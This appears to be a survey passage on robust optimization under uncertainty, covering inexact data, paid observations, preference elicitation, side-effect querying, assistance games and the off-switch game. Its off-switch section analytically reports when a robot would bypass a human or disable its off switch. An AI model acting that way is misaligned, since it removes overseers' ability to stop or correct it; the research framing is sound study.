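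Inventory records are often wrong. De Ruiter, Ben-Tal and colleagues (2014), in *Adjustable Robust Optimization with Decision Rules Based on Inexact Revealed Data*, cite a study that found errors in 65% of them. Their remedy is to treat the reported data as uncertain too. The planner sees only an estimate ζ̂ of the true data ζ, so the affine rule becomes

y(ζ̂) = q + Pζ̂.

Every constraint must now hold for all pairs (ζ, ζ̂) in which both vectors lie in Z and the error ζ − ζ̂ lies in a given set E. The rule is therefore safe for every ζ compatible with the estimate ζ̂.

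The larger uncertainty set does not make the problem much harder. Take the constraint ζᵀx + dᵀ(q + Pζ̂) ≤ 0. For any vector v, its left-hand side equals

dᵀq + ζᵀ(x − v) + ζ̂ᵀ(Pᵀd + v) + (ζ − ζ̂)ᵀv.

Maximizing the last three terms separately, over Z, Z and E respectively, gives an upper bound on the worst case. Under mild conditions, the best v makes this bound exact, so each constraint adds only one extra vector to solve for. If Z and E are polyhedra, the problem is still a linear program.

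De Ruiter and colleagues illustrate the effect of errors with a problem that has one unknown, which can be pictured as follows. A workshop has 1 kg of metal and must promise a customer x units of a product. Each unit takes 1 + a kg, of which a kg ends up as scrap, and a can be anything from 0 to θ. The workshop can exchange r kg of scrap for fresh metal. It wants to promise as much as possible, subject to

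(1 + a)x − r ≤ 1 and r ≤ ax.

If the workshop has to fix r in advance, it must choose r = 0, because there may be no scrap. It can then promise only 1/(1 + θ) units. If it learns a exactly before choosing r, it exchanges all the scrap and can promise 1 unit.

Now suppose it has an estimate â that may be wrong by up to ρ in either direction. It can rely only on the scrap that is certain to exist, which is (â − ρ)x, or nothing if this is negative. The true amount may be larger by 2ρx, and this extra scrap takes up metal that the workshop doesn't get back. It can therefore promise 1/(1 + 2ρ) units, or 1/(1 + θ) if that is more. For θ = 1 this gives:

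| Largest error ρ | Units the workshop can promise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 |

With an error of 0.5, the estimate does not improve the worst-case result, even though it is often informative. An estimate of 0 would show that a is at most 0.5, but an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with every value from 0 to 1. In general, if some estimate is compatible with all of Z, the decision the rule prescribes for that estimate must be safe for all of Z, so the planner could have fixed that decision in advance.

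Treating the estimate â as exact is worse than ignoring it, because the workshop would try to exchange âx kg of scrap, which is more than it has whenever â is greater than a.

De Ruiter and colleagues also tested the method on the three factories from 2004, with demand up to 20% above or below the forecast. In the table below, the planner has an estimate of demand for one period, knows all earlier demand exactly, and knows nothing about later demand. The errors in the estimate are percentages of forecast demand, and the entries are guaranteed costs.

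| Largest error | Estimate of current demand | Estimate of demand one period ago | Estimate of demand two periods ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44,199 | 44,273 | 44,582 |
| 1% | 44,207 | 44,310 | 44,638 |
| 5% | 44,239 | 44,438 | 44,955 |
| 10% | 44,268 | 44,554 | no plan |
| 20% | 44,273 | 44,582 | no plan |

An estimate that may be 20% off adds nothing, since demand is already known to be within 20% of the forecast. The cost differences are small, but without estimates there may be no feasible plan. If exact figures take nine periods to arrive, a planner who uses only those figures has no feasible affine plan. If the planner also has demand estimates accurate to within 10% for the eight most recent past periods, there is one with a guaranteed cost of 45,429.

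Better information can also raise the average cost. Compared with having no estimate, an estimate of current demand accurate to within 1% lowered the guaranteed cost by 66 but raised the average cost in simulations by 261. This can happen because the two-step method optimizes the worst case first.

De Ruiter and colleagues simulated 100 demand histories to see what happens if the planner ignores the errors. When estimates of current demand could be off by 5%, stock fell below the required minimum at some point in 70 histories and rose above the maximum in 44. Errors in older data mattered less. The counts include violations of any size, even a one-unit shortfall in a plan meant to keep stock exactly at the minimum, so they do not show how serious the violations were.

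### Paying to find out

In all these examples, the planner cannot influence what it will know at each stage. In *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, Phebe Vayanos, Angelos Georghiou and Han Yu let the planner choose what to observe. The decision wᵢ is 1 if the planner observes ζᵢ before choosing y, and 0 if not. Each observation may cost money or use up part of a budget. The decision y must be the same for any two data vectors that agree on everything the planner has observed.

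The problem then has four layers:

min over x and w, max over ζ̄ in Z, min over y, max over ζ in Z(w, ζ̄) of F(x, w, y, ζ).

Here Z(w, ζ̄) contains all ζ in Z that agree with ζ̄ on the observed components. The layers correspond to four moves:

1. The planner fixes x and decides what to observe.
2. The adversary picks ζ̄, and the planner sees the components it chose to observe.
3. The planner chooses y.
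4. The adversary can still change the components that the planner has not seen.

The problem becomes the ordinary adjustable problem if the planner observes everything, because the adversary then has nothing left to change in the last move, and the static problem if the planner observes nothing.

The courier in the earlier example can use route A (10 hours), B (11 hours) or C (13 hours), and storms can delay the routes by up to 6 hours in total. Suppose the hospital has permits for all three routes, but the courier has to phone ahead to learn the delay on a route.

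| Routes the courier asks about | Longest journey |
|---|---|
| None | 16 hours |
| C | 14.5 hours |
| A or B | 13.5 hours |
| Any two, or all three | 13⅓ hours |

If the courier asks only about A, the best rule is to take A when its delay is at most 3.5 hours and B otherwise. A long delay on A limits how much the storm can delay the other routes, so one call also gives the courier some information about them. A third call does not improve the worst case. If each call delayed departure by 15 minutes, even the second would take more time than it saved.

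Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu solve such problems approximately by preparing K plans in advance, as in finite adaptability. After the observations, the planner picks the plan with the best worst case over whatever is still unknown. To compute the plans, the method gives each one its own adverse scenario and requires only that all the scenarios agree on the observed data. If the courier learns that A has a delay of 3.5 hours, the scenario for B puts all of the remaining 2.5 hours on B, and the scenario for C puts all of them on C. These two delays cannot both happen, but the courier will take only one of the routes. Using separate scenarios removes one layer of the problem, and duality then turns it into a single mixed-integer program if all the decisions are yes-or-no choices.

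Preparing only a few plans can also be an advantage in itself. Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu give the example of a disaster in which a few helicopters survey some of the affected areas before rescue teams set out. The teams have to train for every plan they might follow, so a short list is easier to use.

They tested the method on random problems against a 2011 method that divides the uncertainty set at preset breakpoints. In the "best box" problem, an agent has a budget for opening boxes with unknown prizes and may keep one that it opens. Choosing which houses to view before buying one has the same structure. In the R&D problem, a firm learns a project's cost and return only by undertaking it, and can start other projects a year later for 80% of their return. The gains below are average improvements in the guaranteed value over a single plan (K = 1).

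| Problem | Prepared plans | Preset breakpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 10 boxes | 177% | 164% |
| 50 boxes | 126% | 109% |
| 10 projects | 67% | 35% |
| 20 projects | 57% | 19% |

A planner with a single plan cannot respond to new information, so these percentages combine the value of the information with the value of being able to respond to it. The box problems needed few plans. With 10 boxes, two plans gave a gain of 154%, three gave 177%, and a fourth added nothing. The problems with 50 boxes took about 14 seconds, compared with almost two hours for the older method.

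The R&D problems were much harder because the uncertain project costs affect the budget constraint. When constraints are uncertain, the size of the mixed-integer program grows exponentially with the number of plans, K. With 25 projects, half of the problems with three plans and all of those with four were still unsolved after two hours. *Robust decision-dependent information discovery is harder than robust optimization* (2026) also studies the extra difficulty of choosing what to observe.

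### Asking what someone wants

The unknown data can also be someone's preferences, and the observations can be their answers to questions. In Los Angeles, more than 66,000 people are homeless on any given night, but only 22,769 housing units became available in a year, according to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020). The agency that allocates the housing must weigh efficiency against fairness. Its staff can say which of two policies they prefer, but would find it very hard to state exact weights for ten or twenty criteria.

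In the model of Vayanos and colleagues, each policy is a vector x of scores and its value is uᵀx, where u is an unknown vector of weights. The uncertainty set contains all initially possible weights, such as all nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Each question asks the user to compare two policies. If they prefer x to x′, then uᵀ(x − x′) ≥ 0, which rules out some of these weights. The questions are here-and-now decisions, and the recommendation is a wait-and-see decision that may depend on the answers. An AI agent that can ask its user for clarification faces a problem of the same form.

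Suppose there are two criteria, fairness with weight u and efficiency with weight 1 − u, and three policies.

| Policy | Fairness | Efficiency | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 + 8u |
| B | 3 | 5 | 5 − 2u |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 + 2u |

If no questions are asked, u can be anything from 0 to 1. Policy C then has the highest worst-case value, 4, and the smallest maximum regret, 3. That regret occurs at u = 1, where A is worth 9 and C is worth 6.

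Now the system may ask one question. If it asks the user to compare A and B, there are two possible answers:

- The user prefers A, so u is at least 0.4. Policy C now guarantees a value of 4.8 and A only 4.2, so a system that goes by worst-case value recommends C. A system that goes by regret recommends A, whose regret is at most 0.6, while that of C can still be 3.
- The user prefers B, so u is at most 0.4. Both criteria recommend B, with a guaranteed value of 4.2 and a regret of at most 0.6.

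The worse of the two answers determines what the question guarantees. The other questions work in the same way.

| Question | Guaranteed value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| A or B? | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| A or C? | 4 | 1 |
| B or C? | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The best question is "B or C?" for worst-case value and "A or B?" for regret. Vayanos and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that the best questions depend on the criterion.

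Many earlier methods are designed to shrink the set of possible weights as quickly as they can, whatever the recommendation is for. Here, that would mean asking "A or C?", which splits the range in half at u = 0.5. But this question does not raise the guaranteed value, and it reduces regret less than "A or B?" does.

### When asking gains nothing

Suppose the agency can also mix policies, for instance by using B for half of the applicants and C for the other half. This mixture is worth 4.5 whatever the weights are, so the agency can guarantee 4.5 without asking any questions. Asking questions cannot raise this guarantee, because u could be 0.25, in which case no policy is worth more than 4.5.

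Vayanos and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the set of possible recommendations is convex. The result is closely related to the earlier theorem on constraint-wise uncertainty, since the unknown weights affect only the objective. They therefore concentrate on problems with a discrete set of recommendations. For these, just evaluating a list of questions is NP-hard, even with only two possible recommendations.

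The result does not hold for regret. In the example, if mixtures are allowed and no question is asked, the smallest maximum regret is 2, achieved by using A for a third of the applicants and C for the rest. Asking "A or B?" first reduces it to at most 0.5. Whether a question is worth asking can therefore depend on the agency's criterion.

### Inconsistent answers

People sometimes give answers that do not fit any set of weights. Vayanos and colleagues allow for this with an error εₖ ≥ 0 for each question k. If the user says that they prefer x to x′, the system concludes only that

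uᵀ(x − x′) ≥ −εₖ,

and the errors for all the questions may add up to at most Γ. A user may thus choose the less valuable policy if the difference is small, but not if it is large. An alternative is to limit the number of wrong answers, but then a wrong answer can be wrong by any amount. If the errors are random and independent, a suitable Γ grows with the square root of the number of questions.

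With Γ = 1 in the example, a user who prefers A to B could have any u of at least 0.3, instead of at least 0.4. The question "A or B?" now leaves a regret of up to 1.2, while "A or C?" still limits it to 1, so "A or C?" is now the better choice. None of the three questions raises the guaranteed value above 4 any more. Policies B and C are so similar in value that a stated preference for C over B no longer rules out any weights.

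An answer of "no preference" implies everything that either of the other answers would, and more, so it is never the worst case and the system does not have to plan for it separately.

### Fixed questionnaires and follow-up questions

The system can fix all its questions in advance, which suits paper questionnaires and studies that compare several people. It can also choose each question after seeing the previous answers. If there are eight policies, each best for a different range of u, three questions chosen this way are enough to find the best policy, because each answer can rule out half of those that remain. A fixed questionnaire would need seven questions to be sure, one for each boundary between neighboring ranges.

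For a fixed list of questions, Vayanos and colleagues give an exact mixed-integer program with one recommendation for each pattern of answers. Ten questions have 1,024 patterns, so they use column-and-constraint generation to avoid listing them all. Choosing questions one at a time is harder to optimize, because the planner's moves and the user's answers alternate many times. In that case, they approximate the solution by solving the fixed-list problem again after each answer. On synthetic data, both methods gave better worst-case value and regret than earlier approaches.

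For the kidney-allocation problem mentioned earlier, Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu used a different kind of question, in which a policymaker rates a policy on a scale from 0 to 1. They simulated 20 policies for ranking patients on the US waiting list and recorded 22 outcomes for each, including transplants by age group and deaths by race. After the policymaker has rated some of the policies, the system recommends the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The table shows the results for eight questions. Regret is scaled so that 1 corresponds to asking nothing and 0 to asking about all 20 policies, in both cases with error-free ratings.

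| Error budget Γ | Regret if the recommendation ignores the answers | Regret if it uses them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.90 |

Eight error-free ratings remove 60% of the regret, but only 32% with an error budget of 0.1. With more than five prepared recommendations, the optimized questions did better than randomly chosen ones in over 90% of comparisons.

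These figures are worst cases over all the answers the model allows, not the responses of actual policymakers, so they do not test whether people's preferences fit a weighted sum of 22 outcomes. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes an experiment on how to prioritize COVID-19 patients, with real respondents recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. The experiment uses follow-up questions and updates the set of possible weights after every answer.

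## An agent unsure of its objective: acting now on what every candidate accepts

An AI agent that can ask its user a question can keep working while it waits for the answer. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long report without saying whether it is for the board or for the press. The agent can read the report and check its figures right away, because both kinds of summary need that. It can decide the tone and length when it knows more.

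This is an adjustable robust problem. Let W be the set of candidate value functions, the objectives that the agent cannot yet rule out. The agent takes an action x now. A clarification, such as the user's answer, then tells it which w in W is the right one, and it takes a second action y. If V(x, y, w) is the resulting value, the two problems are

static: max over x, max over y, min over w in W of V(x, y, w)

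adjustable: max over x, min over w in W, max over y of V(x, y, w).

Maxima and minima swap places because the agent maximizes value instead of minimizing cost. If an action is unacceptable under some candidate objectives, and not just less valuable, the agent also needs a constraint on x that holds for every w in W.

### Two versions and a shared preparation

Suppose the user wants either version A or version B of something, and the wrong version is worth nothing to them. The agent can commit to one version now or produce a compromise. It can also do the preparation that both versions need and finish the job after hearing which one the user wants. This delays the result, which reduces its value by 1 unit.

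| Plan | Value if the user wants A | Value if the user wants B | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Commit to B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Flip a coin, then commit | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 on average |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prepare, finish after the answer | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With only these two candidates, preparing and waiting is by far the best plan. It guarantees 9, while the best the agent can do without waiting is the coin flip.

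### When the user may want a bit of both

The analysis changes if every mixture of A and B is also a candidate. Let λ be a number between 0 and 1, and suppose version A is worth 10λ to the user and version B 10(1 − λ). A user with λ = ½ would be moderately happy with either version, unlike a user who definitely wants one of them but hasn't said which.

If the agent prepares and then learns λ, it finishes the version the user prefers, which is worth the larger of 9λ and 9(1 − λ). Both are 4.5 at λ = ½, so the guarantee of waiting falls from 9 to 4.5. This is now less than the guarantee of flipping a coin and committing at once, which is still worth 5 on average for every λ, since ½ · 10λ + ½ · 10(1 − λ) = 5.

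The minimax theorem explains why. Fix x, and suppose that V is linear in w, that W is convex and compact, and that the agent can choose at random among finitely many actions y. Then

max over p of min over w of E[V(x, y, w)] = min over w of max over y of V(x, y, w),

where p gives the probability of each action y and E is the average over that random choice. The left side is the guarantee of an agent that picks y at random without waiting for the answer, and the right side is the guarantee of an agent that waits. Once the agent in the example has prepared, it can flip a coin to decide which version to finish, and this is worth 4.5 whatever λ is. Waiting for the answer guarantees exactly the same. (The earlier theorem on constraint-wise uncertainty covers this case.)

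Poursoltani and Delage (2019), in *Adjustable robust optimization reformulations of two-stage worst-case regret minimization problems*, prove this result for linear programs. If only the objective is uncertain, the two-stage problem reduces to a single linear program with one y that does not depend on the data. This holds under mild conditions, mainly that every permitted x leaves at least one feasible y. An agent that maximizes its guaranteed value could therefore choose the same x even if it knew it would never get an answer.

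The theorem compares choosing y before the answer with choosing it after, for the same x. It doesn't compare preparing with committing. In the example, preparing does worse than committing because it takes away 1 unit and no plan can guarantee more than 5. At λ = ½, nothing the agent can do is worth more than 5.

Whether the agent can randomize also matters, because a user who gets only one summary may not accept an average over coin flips as a guarantee. Without coin flips, committing guarantees 0 and the compromise guarantees 4, so waiting is again the best plan, with a guarantee of 4.5. If the mixtures aren't realistic candidates, for instance because the user needs the text in either French or German, waiting guarantees 9 as before. By choosing W, the designer therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the agent has a reason to wait.

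### Under regret, waiting still wins

The guarantee depends entirely on the user with λ = ½, for whom even the best plan scores only 5. Knowing the answer doesn't help the agent with this user, since both versions are equally good. Regret instead measures how far each plan falls short of the best the agent could have done for the same user, which is the larger of 10λ and 10(1 − λ).

| Plan | Guaranteed value, A or B only | Guaranteed value with mixtures | Largest regret |
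|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A or to B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Flip a coin, then commit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Prepare, finish after the answer | 9 | 4.5 | 1 |

The largest regrets are the same with and without mixtures. The plan that waits has a regret of 1 when the user wants only A or only B, and 0.5 at λ = ½.

The minimax theorem no longer implies that waiting is worthless, because it requires a function that is concave in w when the adversary maximizes over w. The best attainable value is a maximum of linear functions of w, so it is convex, and so is regret. The coin flip has a regret of 5 at λ = 0 and λ = 1, but 0 at λ = ½. Averaging two candidates with high regret therefore gives one with no regret, but the proof of the no-gain theorem relied on the average having just as much regret.

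Poursoltani and Delage use duality twice to show that the regret problem can still be written as a two-stage robust problem with fixed recourse. The adversary picks w together with an upper bound r on what the agent can still achieve, and the new wait-and-see variable t is an upper bound on what the agent could have achieved with hindsight. The regret is t − r. In the example, r must be at least 9λ and 9(1 − λ), and t must be at least 10λ, 10(1 − λ) and 4. The affine rule t = r + 1 satisfies all these conditions, because 10λ ≤ 9λ + 1 ≤ r + 1 and the same holds for 1 − λ, so the regret never exceeds 1.

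In this form, column-and-constraint generation and affine rules both apply. In general, affine rules give only an upper bound on the smallest possible regret, but Poursoltani and Delage identify conditions under which these rules give the exact first-stage decision.

Waiting doesn't always have the smaller regret. Suppose the compromise is worth 8 to every user instead of 4. At λ = ½, the prepared agent gets 4.5 instead of the compromise's 8, a regret of 3.5. The compromise has a regret of at most 2, so it is the better plan. If the preparation also leaves the compromise open, at a value of 7, the largest regret of waiting is 1 again. Good preparation therefore has to serve the in-between candidates as well as the extreme ones.

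### Choosing a criterion

An agent that judges plans by their guaranteed value, and treats every mixture of its candidate objectives as possible, may see no gain in waiting or asking, even though the answer is often useful. If all values of λ are equally likely, preparing and waiting is worth 6.75 on average, compared with 5 for the coin flip and 4 for the compromise. When an agent is uncertain only about what its user values, regret is usually a more sensible criterion than guaranteed value.

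There is some experimental support for this. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Regan and Boutilier simulated an agent that asks a series of questions about its reward function. After each answer, they computed one policy with the best guaranteed value and one with the smallest maximum regret. Under the true reward function, the regret-based policies had much lower regret, though they took much longer to compute. Measuring regret didn't favor these policies, because for any one reward function, lower regret means higher value.

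Minimizing regret can also help when the unknown is a quantity such as demand. In the earlier test problem from *An Adaptive Three-Stage Algorithm For Solving Adjustable Min-Max-Regret Problems*, the regret plan had almost the same worst-case cost as the plan it was compared with. But its maximal regret was 496 instead of 838, and its cost at the expected demand was 6% lower.

However, regret has two weaknesses that matter for agents. One, raised by Kurtz and van Parys, is that it treats a missed benefit like a loss. Suppose a risky action is worth 100 under one candidate objective and −50 under another, while doing nothing is worth 0 under both. The risky action has a maximum regret of 50 and doing nothing has a maximum regret of 100, so an agent that minimizes maximum regret would take the risk.

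The other weakness is that regret depends on how the designer scales the candidates. If version B is worth 100 instead of 10 to a user who wants it, the coin flip with the smallest maximum regret picks B ten times out of eleven, although no user's ranking of the options has changed. Dividing regret by the best attainable value removes this effect. In the original example, waiting gives every user at least 90% of what they could have had, the coin flip at least 50% and the compromise at least 40%. Poursoltani and Delage's reformulation covers this relative regret too.

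A designer can deal with the first weakness by ruling out unacceptable actions with hard constraints and using regret only to choose among the rest.

### Asking before causing side effects

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a design of this kind. The agent knows its goal but not which side effects the user minds. It sorts the features of its environment into free ones, which it may change; locked ones, which it must not change; and unknown ones. It treats the unknown features as locked until the user gives permission, so its plan respects the user's wishes about them, whatever they are.

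The agent can find the best such plan by solving a linear program. The variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits possibly counting less. The program maximizes total reward and sets x(s, a) to zero for every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

This plan may be slow or may not exist, so the agent can ask one question about up to k features before it moves. For example, a robot has a permitted route that takes 20 minutes. Crossing a carpet would take 8 minutes, going through a closed door would take 14, and going through the door and moving a box would take 10. The robot can ask about two of the three features (the carpet, the door and the box), so it must choose which two.

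| Features in the question | Longest time | Largest regret | What the user permits in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | Door and box |
| Carpet and box | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | Door and box |
| Door and box | 20 minutes | 12 minutes | Carpet only |

The worst-case time is 20 minutes for every question, because the user may refuse everything. A robot that compares questions by worst-case time therefore has no reason to prefer any of them, or to ask at all. If it instead compares them by regret, the time lost compared with the best other question of the same size, it should ask about the carpet and the door.

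With many features, listing every possible question takes too long. Zhang and colleagues first narrow down the features worth asking about, using an algorithm called DomPolicies. In their example, a robot has to cross a house to turn off a switch:

1. If the user permits everything, the best route crosses the carpet.
2. If the carpet is off limits, the best route moves one box and opens an inner door.
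3. If that box is also off limits, the robot moves a second box and opens the same door.
4. If the carpet and both boxes are off limits, the robot takes a longer way around the boxes, again through the door.
5. If the carpet and the door are off limits, no route exists.

These five cases settle all 16 combinations of the four features. The house also has a third box and another door, but no best route changes them, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

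A second algorithm, MMRQ-k, then looks for the best question. It starts with any k features and finds the route that would cause the most regret if the robot asked about them. It adds the features of that route to a pool, tries other questions from the pool, and stops when the pool no longer grows and no untested question remains. It skips questions that cannot do better than one it has already evaluated.

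Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in 1,500 randomly generated rooms, each a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from exhaustive search, in much less time. A greedy method, which adds features to the question step by step, did almost as well on short questions but worse on longer ones. The gap was largest for questions about four features when ten were relevant. Every method did well when the question could cover nearly all the features.

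If a problem is so large that the designer must approximate the search for a question, the agent may ask a less useful one, but it stays safe because its final plan still changes only features it knows to be free. This guarantee holds only if the agent has a complete model of its environment and its list of features covers everything the user cares about.

In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an agent that starts without a safe plan. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before either finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

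More recent work applies targeted questions to physical robots. In one example from *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot arm carries a knife through a kitchen. Its reward depends on its distance from the stove, its distance from a cat and whether the blade points at the cat. Three other features, its distances from a mug, a Lego piece and a Rubik's cube, are irrelevant. Unlike the carpet and the door, the relevant features here vary by degree, so the robot has to learn how much each one matters, not just whether it may change it.

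### Working alongside the user

In an assistance game, the agent and the user act in the same environment, and the agent learns from the user's actions as well as their answers. Both receive the same reward, which depends on parameters θ that only the user knows. The agent's choices can depend on the states and actions it has seen so far, which form its information base, but not on θ. The agent and the user maximize their average reward under a probability distribution over θ, so the model is related to stochastic programming.

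Shah and colleagues (2020) described a robot that prepares a pie crust before asking which filling the user wants. Suppose the crust takes 30 minutes and the filling 10, and the user is away for the first 30 minutes.

- A robot that waits for the answer before it starts finishes after 70 minutes.
- A robot that guesses among three equally likely fillings finishes after 40 minutes, but with the wrong filling two times out of three.
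- A robot that makes the crust first finishes after 40 minutes with the right filling.

Shah and colleagues also showed that, if the user's way of acting is fixed, finding the agent's best response means solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard planning problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state (here, θ). Such problems are generally intractable, and until recently researchers had tested assistance games only on small cases with at most about ten possible goals.

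In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled assistance games up to a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The user wants to build a particular house, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. Some work, such as digging the foundation, requires very little knowledge of the plan, while the final decorations require a lot.

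With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates the probability of each block type at each location and predicts the user's next action, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

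If a block is right with probability p, placing it earns 2p − 1 points on average. If later effects are ignored, the assistant should therefore place any block that is more likely right than wrong. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' agent, it does not restrict itself to what every candidate accepts. This rule suits Minecraft, where anyone can remove a wrong block, but it would be a poor rule for moving boxes with fragile contents.

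The table shows the results with a simulated user.

| Assistant | User's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Neither result measures how much of the help came from work that almost any house would need, rather than from good guesses about a particular house. Laidlaw and colleagues also noted that the assistant learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

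AssistanceZero finds a good response to a given model of the user, but without proving that the two players together do as well as they could. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses this gap. Computing the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing, so the paper proposes learning methods for a subclass called communication games, in which one player's behavior changes more steadily than the other's while they learn.

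### The off-switch game

An agent that knows how probable each candidate is can calculate what waiting is worth. In the example with only two candidates, if the user wants A with probability p, committing to A is worth 10p on average, while preparing and waiting is worth 9. So the agent should wait unless it is more than 90% sure of one version.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this kind of calculation to ask when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the human, and it doesn't know U. It has three choices:

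- act at once, bypassing the human, for a value of U;
- switch itself off, for a value of 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it, for a value of U, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0.

The value of deferring, written Δ, is the average value of waiting minus that of the better of the other two choices. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, then

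Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 20 = 4 on average. A human who always decides correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth 0.8 · 10 = 8 on average. The difference, Δ = 8 − 4 = 4, is the average harm the human prevents, 0.2 · 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human decides rationally, and that it is positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Waiting helps only because the human's decision depends on U. If the switch were pressed at random, the robot would never do better by waiting than by taking the better of the other two choices.

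The value of deferring, Δ, falls as the robot becomes more certain. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the human makes no mistakes, Δ is 0.40σ when the mean is 0, 0.083σ when the mean is one standard deviation from 0, and 0.0085σ when it is two standard deviations from 0.

Human mistakes reduce it further. If the human in the numerical example makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever U is, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e. The robot should then defer only if the human is wrong less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which the human is less likely to make mistakes when more is at stake. For a normal belief with mean μ, they show that

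Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions respond to U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool is a case where the second term is larger. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

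In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty about its objective matched the actual quality of its information. Exaggerating that uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Later models relax the assumption that the human knows U. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, so even a rational human may stop a good action because she lacks information the AI has. That possibility is one of several objections to deferring to the human.

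*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) looks at where the robot's beliefs come from. The human first signals her preferences, and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate how much she values each option, then does nothing, acts or defers. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if its estimates include some uncertainty, so a robot that relies on single best guesses may disable it.

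## What deferral depends on: options kept open and answers that arrive

In the example with versions A and B, preparing and waiting guaranteed a value of 9 because the agent could still finish either version when the answer came. The guarantee also assumed that an answer would come and that the agent had no influence on what it was, but any of these three conditions can fail.

### What an irreversible step costs

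Economists studied the value of keeping options open long before AI researchers did. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, found that the prospect of learning more is itself a reason to postpone an investment that can't be undone, such as building on wild land.

Suppose a firm can drain a marsh this year or next. Draining it now earns 2 in the first year. From the second year on, a drained marsh will be worth either 10 more than a natural one or 12 less, with equal probability, and the firm will find out which before that year starts.

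| Plan | If draining turns out well | If it turns out badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 12 | −10 | 1 |
| Never drain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |

A firm that compares only the first two plans drains the marsh, although waiting is worth five times as much. If no information were coming, waiting would be worth 0, so the information is worth 5. This amount is usually called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The prospect of information means that the firm should drain now only if doing so earns more than 6 in the first year, instead of more than 1. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the same rule for business investment, that a firm should go ahead only if deferring the project costs more than the information is expected to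 be worth.

The argument doesn't need probabilities. The largest regret is 2 for waiting, 10 for draining now, and 12 for never draining. Guaranteed value is less helpful here because it is 0 for both waiting and never draining.

How much the surcharge matters depends on the cost of undoing the step. If the firm could restore the marsh at a cost k of at most 12, draining now would be worth 7 − k/2 on average, which is more than 5 when k is below 4. An agent likewise has no reason to hold back from a step it can easily reverse.

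Information doesn't always arrive by itself, though. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it comes with time, whatever the firm decides. Suppose instead that the firm can learn the effects of draining only by draining some of the marsh. Waiting is then worth nothing. But the firm could drain a tenth of the marsh, which earns 0.2 in the first year, and drain the rest only if the trial goes well. If all values are proportional to area, this plan is worth 0.2 + ½ · 10 − ½ · 1.2 = 4.6 on average. So a small irreversible step can be worth taking for the information it provides. Similarly, an agent might send the user one finished page before writing the other forty.

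The result can also fail when the investment can vary in size and its benefits are not proportional to that size. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the result holds more widely than economists generally recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

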